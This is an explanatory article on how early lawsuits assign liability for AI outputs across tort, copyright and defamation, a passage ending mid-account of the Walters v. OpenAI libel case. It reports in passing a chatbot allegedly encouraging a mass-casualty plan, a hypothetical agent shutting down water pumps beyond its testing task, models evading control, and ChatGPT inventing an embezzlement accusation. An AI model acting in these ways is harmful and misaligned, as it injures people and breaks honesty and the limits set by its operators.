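# How early AI lawsuits may shape liability for catastrophic harm

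## Why might a lawsuit over a chatbot's error matter for a catastrophe?

AI liability is the law that determines who, if anyone, must pay when an AI system causes harm. In the United States and England it consists mostly of tort law, the rules on compensating people for wrongful injury. Judges developed these rules case by case, and the rules apply to a new technology even before a legislature has passed a statute about it. In the last few years courts have had to apply them, along with copyright law, to AI models that write text and hold conversations. The disputes concern song lyrics that models reproduce, false accusations that they make up, and chatbots that plaintiffs say encouraged a vulnerable person's suicide.

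Many of these cases raise some version of the question of who has acted when a model produces an output. It might be the company that built the model, the company that offers it to the public, the person who typed the prompt, or nobody. Attribution is the legal decision about whose act an output or action counts as.

Most of the suits so far concern one victim or one catalogue of songs. But some of the defendants also build the models that governments fear could help someone make a biological weapon or disable a power grid. If a model did so, the victims' lawyers would look for precedents, including those that courts are setting now. One suit already comes close to such a case. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reported that a father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to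 take his own life. Google responded that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline several times.

### From developer to victim

Several parties are usually involved when an AI model harms someone. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company that uses it in its own service or business. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The user prompts the model. The victim may be the user or someone who had nothing to do with the model.

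Suppose a company runs an online neighbourhood guide on a model it rents from a developer. A user asks whether the corner shop's owner is honest, and the guide falsely replies that the owner has a conviction for theft. The shop loses customers.

If a court treats the deployer as the speaker, the shopkeeper can sue it for its own false statement, much as if an employee had typed the sentence. If the developer is the speaker, the shopkeeper has a claim against a firm that probably doesn't know the shop exists. Treating the user as the speaker seems odd if the user only asked a question, but less odd if the user coaxed the model into making the accusation and then posted it on a local forum. If the user is the speaker, the two companies are suppliers of a tool, and the shopkeeper must show that one of them did something wrong in supplying it. A court could also decide that nobody spoke. The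 shopkeeper cannot sue the model, because it is not a legal person, so if no human or company counts as the speaker either, the shopkeeper bears the loss.

English lawyers have a tentative answer for this example. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement of the law, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Whittaker, a member of the taskforce's expert group, summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* and reports that the taskforce thinks a business using AI to publish content will most likely be liable as a commercial publisher. The business would also lose several of the usual defences if no human had reviewed the text. On this view, the deployer would bear the shopkeeper's loss.

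### When the harm is catastrophic

A similar case could involve a city's water supply instead of a shop. An extremist might ask a model how to poison the water and follow its instructions. Or a utility company might use an AI agent, which is a model that can take actions such as sending messages or running software. The company tells the agent to test its network, and the agent shuts down the pumps.

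The candidates for "who acted" are the same as before, and the choice among them matters a good deal for liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce on both autonomous action and misuse. If an AI acts autonomously, it is "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If a bad actor misuses the AI, the developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous, or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purposes, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the company to be liable for misuse. On this reading, the same developer, with the same model and the same number of deaths, would probably be liable in the case of the pumps and probably not in the case of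 the poison.

How large must a harm be to count as catastrophic? California's legislature put numbers on it in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. They are the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and property damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

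- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from combinations of software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The drafters referred to what the conduct would have been if a human had committed it because a model cannot legally commit murder. The statute covers safety plans and incident reports but does not settle who compensates the victims.

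For questions of compensation, catastrophic harm is better defined slightly more widely, as mass death or injury, or damage in the billions of dollars, from one event or a linked series. The definition includes a linked series because an AI agent that broke into forty hospitals in a month could otherwise be treated as having caused forty separate incidents rather than one disaster.

### The forms of liability

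Direct liability is responsibility for one's own wrongful act, while secondary liability is responsibility for helping, encouraging or profiting from someone else's. Vicarious liability is the form of secondary liability that rests on a relationship and requires no fault. For example, if a delivery driver runs someone over on the job, the employer pays. Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that no one can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does by itself, because the system is not a legal person whose wrong an employer could answer for. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully.

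Large damages can depend on whether a company's liability is direct or secondary. The music industry won a $1 billion jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider, over songs that its subscribers had downloaded illegally. The subscribers were the direct infringers, so the case against Cox was secondary. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court threw out the verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a service provider is now liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. According to the same analysis, AI companies are likely to benefit. A developer would therefore much prefer a court to find that the user made the infringing copy.

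Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care when one owes a duty of care. The plaintiff must prove the duty, the breach, an injury, and a causal link, which includes showing that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated that kind of harm. This last requirement is hard to apply to AI. Liz Och, a Denver litigator interviewed in 2026 for Law Week Colorado's *Courts consider*, imagines a jury in 2030 trying to work out what was foreseeable in 2026.

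Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The textbook case is blasting with dynamite. Products liability is the set of rules, some of them strict, on harm from defective products. In the usual American version, the victim must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). These rules apply only to products, and courts have typically regarded software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes.

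For now, negligence is the safest claim for a plaintiff. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls it the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. This complicates the subject because a negligence claim does not always require attributing the model's output to the developer. The victims of the poisoned water could accept that the extremist did the poisoning and still argue that the developer was careless in releasing a model that would explain how. They would be suing the developer for releasing the model, regardless of who counts as the author of the instructions.

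The shopkeeper could not easily sue in negligence, because courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, such as lost sales, without injury to body or property. The shopkeeper would therefore have to turn to defamation, the law of false statements that damage a reputation, where a court must first decide who spoke.

### What makes a ruling bind

A ruling can be famous without binding any other court. In common-law systems, such as those of England and nearly all of the United States, a court must follow the earlier decisions of the courts above it. The US Supreme Court's decisions bind every other federal court, and those of each regional court of appeals bind the trial courts in its region. A court of appeals normally decides cases in panels of three judges, and a decision by all its judges sitting together also binds later panels, as Georgetown Law's *Which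 Court is Binding* (2025) explains.

Trial judges are at the bottom of this hierarchy, and their decisions do not bind judges in other cases. In a dispute over drug regulation, one company cited rulings in its favour by another trial judge in the same district. The Ninth Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states, was not persuaded. It quoted the Supreme Court's statement that a federal trial judge's decision does not bind any other judge, or even the same judge in a different case.

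Most tort law is state law, which limits how far a ruling reaches. Florida's supreme court has the final say on whether a chatbot's developer was negligent under Florida law, but its decision doesn't bind courts applying Texas law. Federal judges who hear such claims have to predict how the state's own judges would rule. Copyright law is federal, so one Supreme Court decision, like the one on Cox, applies nationwide. A mistaken rule could therefore spread much faster in copyright than in negligence.

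Even a high court's ruling binds other courts only through its holding, the part needed to decide the case. Suppose an appeal court finds that the neighbourhood guide published the accusation against the shopkeeper, and adds that the model's developer would also have been liable if the shopkeeper had sued it. The finding about the guide is a holding, but the comment on the developer is a passing remark, which later judges may find persuasive or ignore. If the court finds that the one person who read the accusation never believed it, the case can end without a decision on who made it.

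The stage of the case matters as well. A motion to dismiss is an early request to end a case on the ground that the complaint would fail even if its facts were true. A judge who denies the motion has decided only that the plaintiff might win. The defendant usually cannot appeal until there is a final judgment, and many cases end before then. For example, Megan Garcia sued Google and the owner of the platform Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had grown deeply attached to a chatbot on the platform, died by suicide. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) called the litigation "potentially pathbreaking", but the companies settled in January 2026. The case therefore produced only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which no other court has to follow.

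Other courts may still choose to follow the ruling, and they sometimes follow texts that are not rulings. The UK taskforce's statement has no legal force, but according to Whittaker, courts and practitioners have widely cited its two earlier statements, on cryptoassets and digital securities.

In civil-law systems such as those of Germany and France, the main source of law is a written code, and earlier judgments generally do not formally bind later courts. Lower courts still tend to follow the highest ones, so the difference from England is smaller in practice than in theory. But a civil-law judge is freer to return to the code and interpret it afresh.

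### The lock-in claim

The worry about early AI cases can now be put precisely. Earlier decisions commonly affect which later ones are likely, an effect called path dependence. Lock-in is a strong form of it, in which a rule persists although a better one is available. Applied to AI, the claim has three steps:

1. Early cases settle attribution.
2. Later courts follow them.
3. The rule they follow reaches cases of catastrophic harm.

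All three have to hold. If, for illustration, each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three holding would be one in eight. A claim can therefore be unlikely overall even when each step sounds likely. A rule that survives because it is a good one would also not count as lock-in.

Early cases may leave attribution undecided because the parties settle first, as Garcia and the companies did, or because the judge decides the case on other grounds. But Ramakrishnan lists at least nine suits against OpenAI in California's state courts alone, and an appeal in any of them could produce a ruling on attribution that binds trial judges across the state.

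Later courts don't have to follow an early ruling, either. A court in another state can disagree, a higher court can reverse it, and a legislature can rewrite the rule, as Congress could with the one from the Cox case. Och expects judges without precedents to use analogies, and thinks the results could differ between jurisdictions.

The step from ordinary cases to catastrophic ones looks the weakest. A ruling on who published a false statement applies defamation law, but people injured by poisoned water would sue mainly for negligence, where the developer's own carelessness can be enough to make it liable.

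Lawyers and commentators disagree about how much weight the early rulings will carry. In a June 2025 opinion piece supporting federal legislation, AI Frontiers predicted that without federal rules, rulings in suits like Garcia's would probably be "the default path" for dealing with AI harms. Garcia's case later ended without a verdict. Ramakrishnan makes a more careful case for concern, arguing that when regulation comes, it will probably build in part on the concepts and liability rules that judges have already developed. If so, an early rule could persist in regulation after courts have abandoned it. The UK taskforce is less worried because it thinks the common law has absorbed disruptive technologies before and is flexible enough to absorb AI. If it is right, that flexibility should also make it easier for judges to abandon a bad early answer.

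## Who makes the copy when a model reproduces protected work?

Judges in copyright cases have been deciding for thirty years who acts when a machine carries out a user's command, so AI companies and their opponents have plenty of precedents to argue over. Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy a work. Anyone who copies it without permission or a legal excuse infringes directly, even if they didn't know it was protected. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Many concern how companies train models. Others raise the attribution question of who made the copy when a user types a prompt and the model outputs a song lyric or a newspaper article.

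Protected text can get into a model's output in several ways. A student might paste a textbook chapter into a study tool and ask for a summary. A search service might fetch a newspaper article from the web to answer a user's question and have a model rewrite it. Or the model might have memorised the text. Lemley and Cooper explain that a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can record statistical relationships strong enough for the model to reproduce a training text word for word or nearly so, even though they do not store documents as a database does. An American court has ruled on a study tool, other American courts are hearing arguments about a search service, and a German court has ruled on memorised lyrics.

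### Photocopiers and video recorders

In the United States, a direct infringer must have engaged in volitional conduct, meaning conduct that caused the copy to be made. Despite its name, the requirement doesn't depend on intent to infringe, so an innocent copier can still be liable.

The volitional conduct doctrine comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, posted some of the church's texts to an online discussion group. The computers of Netcom, an internet provider, automatically stored his messages and passed them on, and two organisations linked to the church sued both Erlich and Netcom. They had a respectable argument against Netcom, because an American appeals court had recently held that merely loading a work into a computer's memory makes a copy. On that view, every computer that carried Erlich's messages had infringed.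 A federal trial judge in California rejected the direct infringement claim against Netcom. He reasoned that direct infringement needs some element of volition or causation, which is missing when somebody else uses the defendant's system to make a copy, and he compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier that the public can use. Goranin (2025), in *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes the doctrine as a response to the harshness of the memory rule and says later judges developed it into a test of proximate cause, meaning a link between conduct and harm that is close enough to justify liability.

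The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied the idea to a commercial recording service in Cartoon Network v. CSC (2008). The cable company Cablevision let customers record programmes on its central computers instead of on a box at home. Television companies argued that Cablevision made the recordings, but the court held that the customers did, because the system copied a programme automatically when a customer chose it. The court contrasted this with a copy shop, where an employee decides to operate the machine after a customer asks for a copy. It also noted that Cablevision chose the channels but not the programmes on them. This gave the company less control over the recordings than over its video-on-demand service, for which it chose each title in advance.

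The Supreme Court made the doctrine less certain in 2014 with American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo. Aereo assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna and streamed broadcast television over the internet. The system did nothing until a subscriber clicked, but the majority held that Aereo itself performed the programmes in public, largely because its service was so similar to cable television. Justice Scalia, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the subscribers were the ones who acted. He wrote that most cases of this kind come down to whether the defendant or its customers select the copyrighted material.

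The majority did not abolish the volition requirement, and appeals courts have continued to apply it. In 2017, for example, the Fifth Circuit applied it in *BWP Media USA v. T & S Software Associates*, upholding a ruling for the owner of the web forum HairTalk, whose users had posted other people's photographs. The Ninth Circuit observed in 2023 that every federal appeals court to consider the requirement had adopted some version of it.

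### Students, flashcards and watermarks

On 14 July 2026, Judge Wesley Hsu of the US District Court for the Central District of California applied these precedents to AI study tools in *Barkley and Associates, Inc. v. Quizlet, Inc* (2026). Barkley publishes exam-preparation material for nurses, and Quizlet is a study site with more than 60 million users. Barkley's representative admitted that students had uploaded its material to the site. Quizlet's AI tools turned uploads into study guides, summaries and practice questions. Quizlet is a deployer that uses models from OpenAI and Google and builds none of its own.

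Judge Hsu granted Quizlet summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence. He held that the students had engaged in the volitional conduct, because they chose what to put into the tools and told the tools what to do with it. Barkley had offered some evidence that Quizlet did more. One of Quizlet's witnesses had testified that the summaries in its study guides "are not user generated" but come from AI, and Barkley's staff had screenshots of the chat feature "spitting out Barkley materials". The judge thought the testimony was fully consistent with students using a tool. The prompts in the screenshots were for new questions "based on this barkley flashcard set", so they also referred to material that users had uploaded.

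The order adopts Scalia's question about who selects the material and calls his dissent in Aereo "instructive". Dissents are not binding, and this one argued for the result the majority rejected. But Judge Hsu probably did not need it, because the Ninth Circuit had already held in Fox v. Dish (2014), a case about a home video recorder, that a company does not become the copier by operating a system that copies at the user's command. That decision binds trial judges in California.

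The comparison with a recorder or a photocopier fits a summary less well than it fits a television programme. A photocopier reproduces the page it is given, but a student who asks for a summary does not choose which of Barkley's sentences appear in it. Judge Hsu treated the choice of source material as enough. That is hard to fault on these facts, because as far as the evidence showed, anything of Barkley's in the output had come from an upload. Barkley alleged that Quizlet's tools also supplied its content without any upload, but Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Quizlet wins summary judgment* (2026) notes that the judge found no evidence of this. The same reasoning would be much weaker if a student had uploaded nothing and received a page that the model had memorised.

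The ruling is a trial judge's order, so it binds no other court, and Barkley's request that Judge Hsu reconsider it was still pending on 10 August. The thin record also limits what other judges can learn from it. Barkley's lawyers suggested that some of the unidentified uploaders might be Quizlet, but they first raised this at the hearing, and the judge refused to consider it. He also found that Quizlet qualified for a statutory safe harbour, which protects sites that store material for users and promptly remove infringing items when notified. Quizlet had removed 3,881 study sets. An appeal court might therefore be able to uphold much of the result on that ground without deciding who made the copies.

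Four months earlier, a jury had found against a similar site, Learneo's Course Hero, which also hosts study material that students upload. The judgment in *Post University, Inc. v. Learneo, Inc* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Connecticut, records a verdict of 4 March that awarded the university about $75.4 million for violations of the rules on copyright management information, such as titles, authors' names and copyright notices. The jury found 3,015 violations and awarded $25,000 for each. It awarded $114.85 for copyright infringement itself.

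*Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026), by the law firm Thompson Coburn, compares the two cases. According to the firm, the jury heard that Course Hero had removed the university's information, added its own logos, watermarks and copyright notices, and put the documents behind a paywall. The firm concludes that liability depends on whether a platform merely provides infrastructure or becomes the actor itself.

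That contrast is probably too simple. Nearly all of the money was for removing or falsifying ownership information, which is a different wrong from copying, and Course Hero could hardly blame students for adding Course Hero's logo. Instead, the company argues in motions that BYU Copyright Blog's *Movement in Post Case* describes that it lacked the necessary knowledge and intent, and that the information it added was not misleading. *Course Hero Operator Wants 'Whopping' $75M IP Verdict Cut* (Weld, 2026) reports that the company asked in May for a new trial or a smaller award. A jury's verdict is not a precedent, but this one shows that deployers are exposed when their software adds, removes or rebrands material without users asking for it, because they cannot easily argue that the users did everything.

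### Who presses Perplexity's button?

Perplexity sells an AI search service. When a user asks a question, the software finds relevant web pages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued the company in December 2025. They object both to its copying of articles to build the service and to answers that allegedly reproduce articles in full or in part.

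In its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed in April, Perplexity asks the judge to dismiss the claims about answers and leaves the claim about building the service for later. It relies on Cartoon Network, a Second Circuit decision that binds trial judges in New York. Perplexity argues that the user presses the button and everything after that is automatic. In Cartoon Network, the court held that Cablevision's customers made the copies, even though Cablevision chose which channels they could record and designed its system to copy television. Perplexity considers its own position stronger because it did not design its service to reproduce articles.

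Perplexity has made the same argument against other publishers. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reports its motion against Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster, and Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* covers another against CNN. The judges do not appear to have ruled on any of these motions yet.

Britannica and Merriam-Webster reply that copying articles and generating answers from them are parts of an integrated system that infringes as a whole, according to MLex's *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims against Perplexity* (2025). The law firm Spencer West's *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield* suggests that a court could treat the design of a system as the volitional act, even though no employee picks an article when a question arrives, if the company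 designed it to crawl restricted articles, keep them in usable form and generate substitutes for them.

The answer to Scalia's question about selection seems to depend on what the Perplexity user asks for. In some of the prompts in the complaints, the user asks for the contents of a particular Times article and has plainly selected the work. But if a user asks only why a bridge collapsed, and Perplexity's software picks the Tribune's report from the web and repeats three paragraphs of it, the software has selected the article. Perplexity acknowledges in its brief that a system can infringe directly when it retrieves protected material without a specific request from a user, and cites a 2016 Second Circuit decision to that effect. How specific a request must be is likely to be contested.

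Perplexity also says that the newspapers or their lawyers probably typed the prompts in the complaints themselves, and describes these as atypical behaviour produced for litigation. If the user makes the copy, a newspaper that copies its own article infringes nothing, and the plaintiffs would have to find real readers who had done the same thing.

According to a footnote in the brief, the argument was not before Judge Sidney Stein when he considered the Times's earlier suit against OpenAI. So a major case can progress quite far without a ruling on who makes the copies, because nobody has asked for one.

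### What Cox leaves of secondary liability

If users make the copies, copyright owners will usually still want the company to pay, since it has more money and is easier to find. They then have to rely on secondary liability, and Cox v. Sony has made one form of it much harder to prove.

A monitoring company working for the music industry told Cox, the internet provider, of more than 160,000 instances of suspected piracy linked to its subscribers' connections, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox warned and suspended some subscribers, but the record companies thought it had let known infringers stay. In 2019 the jury agreed and awarded $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 each by Stohr's calculation in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. The Fourth Circuit threw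 out the award and the finding of vicarious liability. It upheld the finding of contributory liability, a form of secondary liability for helping or encouraging an infringer, reasoning that Cox had supplied a service knowing that some customers would use it to infringe.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding too. It left open two routes, inducing infringement and tailoring a service to it, and both are ways of proving that the provider intended its service to be used for infringement. Inducement means actively encouraging infringement, as Grokster did when it promoted its file-sharing software as a way to get copyrighted music. Internet access has too many lawful uses to count as tailored to infringement.

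A general-purpose model also has many lawful uses, and a company that forbids infringement in its terms of service and avoids advertising it would be hard to hold liable by either route. Perplexity makes this argument against the newspapers. It also argues that Cox has undone part of Judge Stein's 2025 ruling in the Times's suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, because he relied on the older rule that a company could be liable for knowingly and materially contributing to infringement. If Perplexity is right, a case about internet providers weakened an early AI ruling about a year after it was issued.

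All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but only seven agreed on the rule. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the evidence did not establish the intent needed to hold Cox liable, but she wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", as Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports. *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a note from the intellectual property lawyers' association AIPLA, explains that she would have kept the material contribution test and left room for other forms of secondary liability, such as aiding and abetting, which means knowingly assisting someone else's wrong. For an AI company, the disagreement would matter most if it kept serving a user it knew was extracting whole books from its model. That knowledge alone would not make the company liable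 under the majority's rule, though it might at least be part of a case under Sotomayor's approach.

The majority opinion has also drawn criticism for its brevity. The Bloomberg Law commentary *High Court Should’ve Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* argues that a Supreme Court opinion should explain the reasons for a rule and help lower courts apply it, and that this rule may be simple to state but complicated in practice. AI will probably cause some of these complications. For instance, a court might have to decide whether a company that trains a small model on one author's novels and sells it as a writing assistant has tailored its service to infringement.

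Vicarious liability survives Cox, because the Supreme Court considered only contributory liability in that case. In copyright, a defendant is vicariously liable if it could supervise the infringement and had a direct financial interest in it. Barkley's vicarious claim against Quizlet failed, partly because Barkley could not show that anyone had subscribed to get its material. Quizlet's paying customers got more use of the AI tools but no additional content. A company that charges for general access to its model might make the same defence. A copyright owner could then be left with only the user to sue, having lost the direct claim against the company because the user made the copy, the contributory claim under Cox, and the vicarious claim because it could not show that anyone had subscribed to get that particular song.

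### Courts that blame the operator

The Regional Court in Munich reached the opposite conclusion on attribution in GEMA v. OpenAI on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued because ChatGPT would produce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held OpenAI responsible for the output and rejected its argument that responsibility lay with the user who typed the prompt. It reasoned that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics and was responsible for the models' design and for what they memorised, and that the prompts were so simple that the model determined the content of the answer.

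American and German copyright law differ, but the facts explain much of the difference between the Munich ruling and Quizlet. Barkley's text appeared in Quizlet's outputs because students had put it there, whereas the lyrics appeared in ChatGPT's outputs because OpenAI had put them into the training data. A test based on who selected the protected material can therefore consistently assign responsibility to the students in the California case and to OpenAI in the Munich case.

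The match isn't perfect, because a user who asks ChatGPT for a particular song has also selected something. An American judge would have to decide whether that user resembles Cablevision's customers, who chose programmes from channels that the company supplied. If so, the user makes the copy. A model that has memorised lyrics might instead resemble a video-on-demand library, which the company fills beforehand. But OpenAI did not stock its model with songs in order to hand them out, and developers generally try to prevent such output.

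The Munich court also held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics. If an American court agreed, it would hardly matter who prompted the output, because a copy would exist before anyone used the model. Lemley and Cooper predict a somewhat narrower rule in the United States. They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the leading cases, but this prediction does not look like advocacy for them. Under such a rule, a developer could be liable for a song that is easy to extract but not for another song in the same training data.

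The Munich ruling was open to appeal. Courts across the European Union may soon have guidance from the EU's Court of Justice anyway, because a Hungarian court has referred a very similar question to it in Like Company v. Google. In that case, a news publisher complained that Google's chatbot had reproduced parts of one of its articles. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether a chatbot's provider makes the reproduction when a user's prompt refers to a press article and the answer displays some of the article's text. The Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law binds national courts in all member states, so its answer could settle the point across the EU, which a Munich judgment could not do.

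The English High Court dealt with the same problem under trade mark law in Getty Images v. Stability AI. Some early versions of Stability's image generator had produced pictures with versions of Getty's watermarks. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, reports that the court held Stability liable for trade mark infringement in the outputs and that a model's provider cannot shift this liability to users. This result is easier to accept for a watermark than for a lyric the user requested, because few users want a stock-photo watermark on their picture. In Quizlet, by contrast, Barkley's trade mark claim failed because Barkley's name appeared on the site only in material and titles that students had supplied.

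In 2024, China's Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI provider liable for generated images that infringed copyright in the Japanese superhero Ultraman. Michael Goodyear's *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this the first ruling on copyright infringement by generative AI. These foreign decisions do not bind American judges, but they show that courts can decline to attribute the copy to the user, even when the user typed the command.

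### A copier who is not an author

American law appears inconsistent in how it treats the person who types a prompt. That person generally gets no copyright in the output, even if it is original and valuable, but may count as the one who made the copy if the output infringes somebody else's copyright.

*Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026) explains who can claim authorship of AI-generated work. The Copyright Office protects a human's selection and modification of AI material, but not material that comes from prompts alone. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, it registered the text and the arrangement of the pages but not the AI-generated images. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a ruling that an AI system cannot be an author. The case is less relevant to prompts than its fame suggests, because Stephen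 Thaler had named the machine as the author and did not claim to have created the image through his prompts.

Goodyear explains that the Copyright Office refuses registration because neither the developer nor the user controls the specific expression in a model's output. He argues that infringement also depends on control over the expression, and so sees a conflict in treating a user who had too little control to be the author as the person who made the copy.

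A user can often be a copier without being an author, because authorship requires a creative contribution, whereas copying requires only causing a copy to exist. Someone who photocopies a novel has copied it without writing a word of it. Likewise, a user who asks a model for the first five paragraphs of a named article, and receives them, has contributed nothing creative but can still be called a copier.

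The conflict is more serious when the user did not ask for the work at all. Goodyear imagines a student, Shane, who asks Anthropic's model Claude for a love song for his boyfriend and gets lyrics much like Taylor Swift's "Love Story". Shane did not write those lyrics, and he did not select them either. He chose a genre, and the resemblance came from the model. Here the reason for denying him authorship, that the model determined the expression, is also a reason to doubt that he caused the copying. To call him the direct infringer would be harsh as well, since ignorance is no defence and damages can reach $150,000. (Shane also performs the song and puts it on YouTube. Those are his own acts, and he could be liable for them whoever made the first copy.)

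The two doctrines can be reconciled if courts treat users as copiers only when they select the protected work, by uploading it or asking for it. Quizlet is consistent with this, because the students selected Barkley's material. Perplexity's argument that whoever presses the button makes the copy is broader and would also cover Shane. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) dealt with authorship and left the allocation of liability to a later part, so the Office has not had to address the conflict in one document.

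### A jury instruction or a new defendant?

Goranin would keep the volition requirement and proposes an instruction that judges could give jurors to help them apply it. He examines how well the old comparisons with copy shops and photocopiers fit generative AI. He treats volition as a question of proximate cause that helps to frame a case but does not decide it alone, since fair use and secondary liability also matter. He also considers whether a developer's precautions against infringing outputs should count when a jury decides who caused a copy.

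This has the advantage of letting the answer vary with the facts. A jury could reasonably blame a user who spent an hour defeating a model's filters and excuse Shane. But precautions are hard to weigh in a test of causation, because a filter that blocks most song lyrics is evidence both that the developer tried not to copy and that it had control over the output. The test could also turn direct infringement into a sort of negligence claim, in which a careful company escapes liability for a copy that a careless one would have to pay for. Copyright owners would object that copiers have always been liable, even when they were careful.

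Leaving attribution to juries would also make lock-in less likely. Judge Hsu decided the question himself, finding that reasonable jurors could not differ on it, and other judges can cite his reasons. A jury gives a verdict without reasons, so if most of these disputes went to juries, the early cases would produce few statements of law for later courts to follow.

Goodyear wants courts to treat the AI system itself as the direct infringer. He argues that in most cases neither the developer nor the user acts with volition, and that the system determines whether an output contains protected expression. The law already treats companies as legal persons, so it could create a similar fiction for AI systems. This would move the argument about humans and companies to secondary liability, where their knowledge and intentions count. The system itself would not be expected to pay. Developers or users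 who encouraged infringement would be liable. So would a developer that learned of a specific problem, such as Shane's lyrics, and failed to act against similar outputs. Goodyear calls this a notice-and-revision test. He thinks it would be fairer than automatic liability, which could deter small companies from entering the market and would not prevent outputs that nobody can reliably predict.

One objection is that American courts have shown no willingness to make software a legal person, and companies acquired that status through legislation. A legislature willing to grant software personhood could instead write the notice-and-revision rule into a statute without it.

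The Supreme Court's later decision in Cox creates a more serious problem for Goodyear's 2024 proposal. The proposal's notice-and-revision test relies on material contribution, the basis of liability that the majority rejected. Under Cox, a developer that knows about Shane's lyrics and does nothing has neither induced infringement nor tailored its service to it. If the AI system were the direct infringer today, its developer would usually escape contributory liability, and the system would have no money to pay damages.

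The copyright owner would then turn to vicarious liability, which might make the developer liable too readily. A developer can supervise its own model far more closely than Cox can supervise its subscribers, and it earns money from the model's output. A court that accepted the fiction could easily hold even the most careful developer liable for its model, as an employer is liable for an employee, which is the result Goodyear specifically wanted to avoid.

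## Who is speaking when a chatbot defames someone?

Defamation law has its own version of the copyright question, because the plaintiff must show who made the damaging statement. In the United States, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant "published" a false and harmful statement about them, which means communicating it to at least one other person. The plaintiff must also prove fault. For a private person, that usually means negligence, or taking less care over the truth than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

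Courts consider who made a statement as part of the publication element of defamation, but a judge can decide a case on other grounds without reaching that question. The judge in the best-known American case did so, leaving open whether a chatbot's sentence is the company's own statement. A Munich court, however, held that Google was the speaker.

### The journalist who checked

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun news site AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) retells the exchange from the court's decision. Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. He then gave it a link to the document, and it answered that it had no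 access to the internet. After two more attempts with the same link, it produced a summary anyway. According to this summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. When Riehl asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT replied that its information ended in September 2021, well before the foundation sued.

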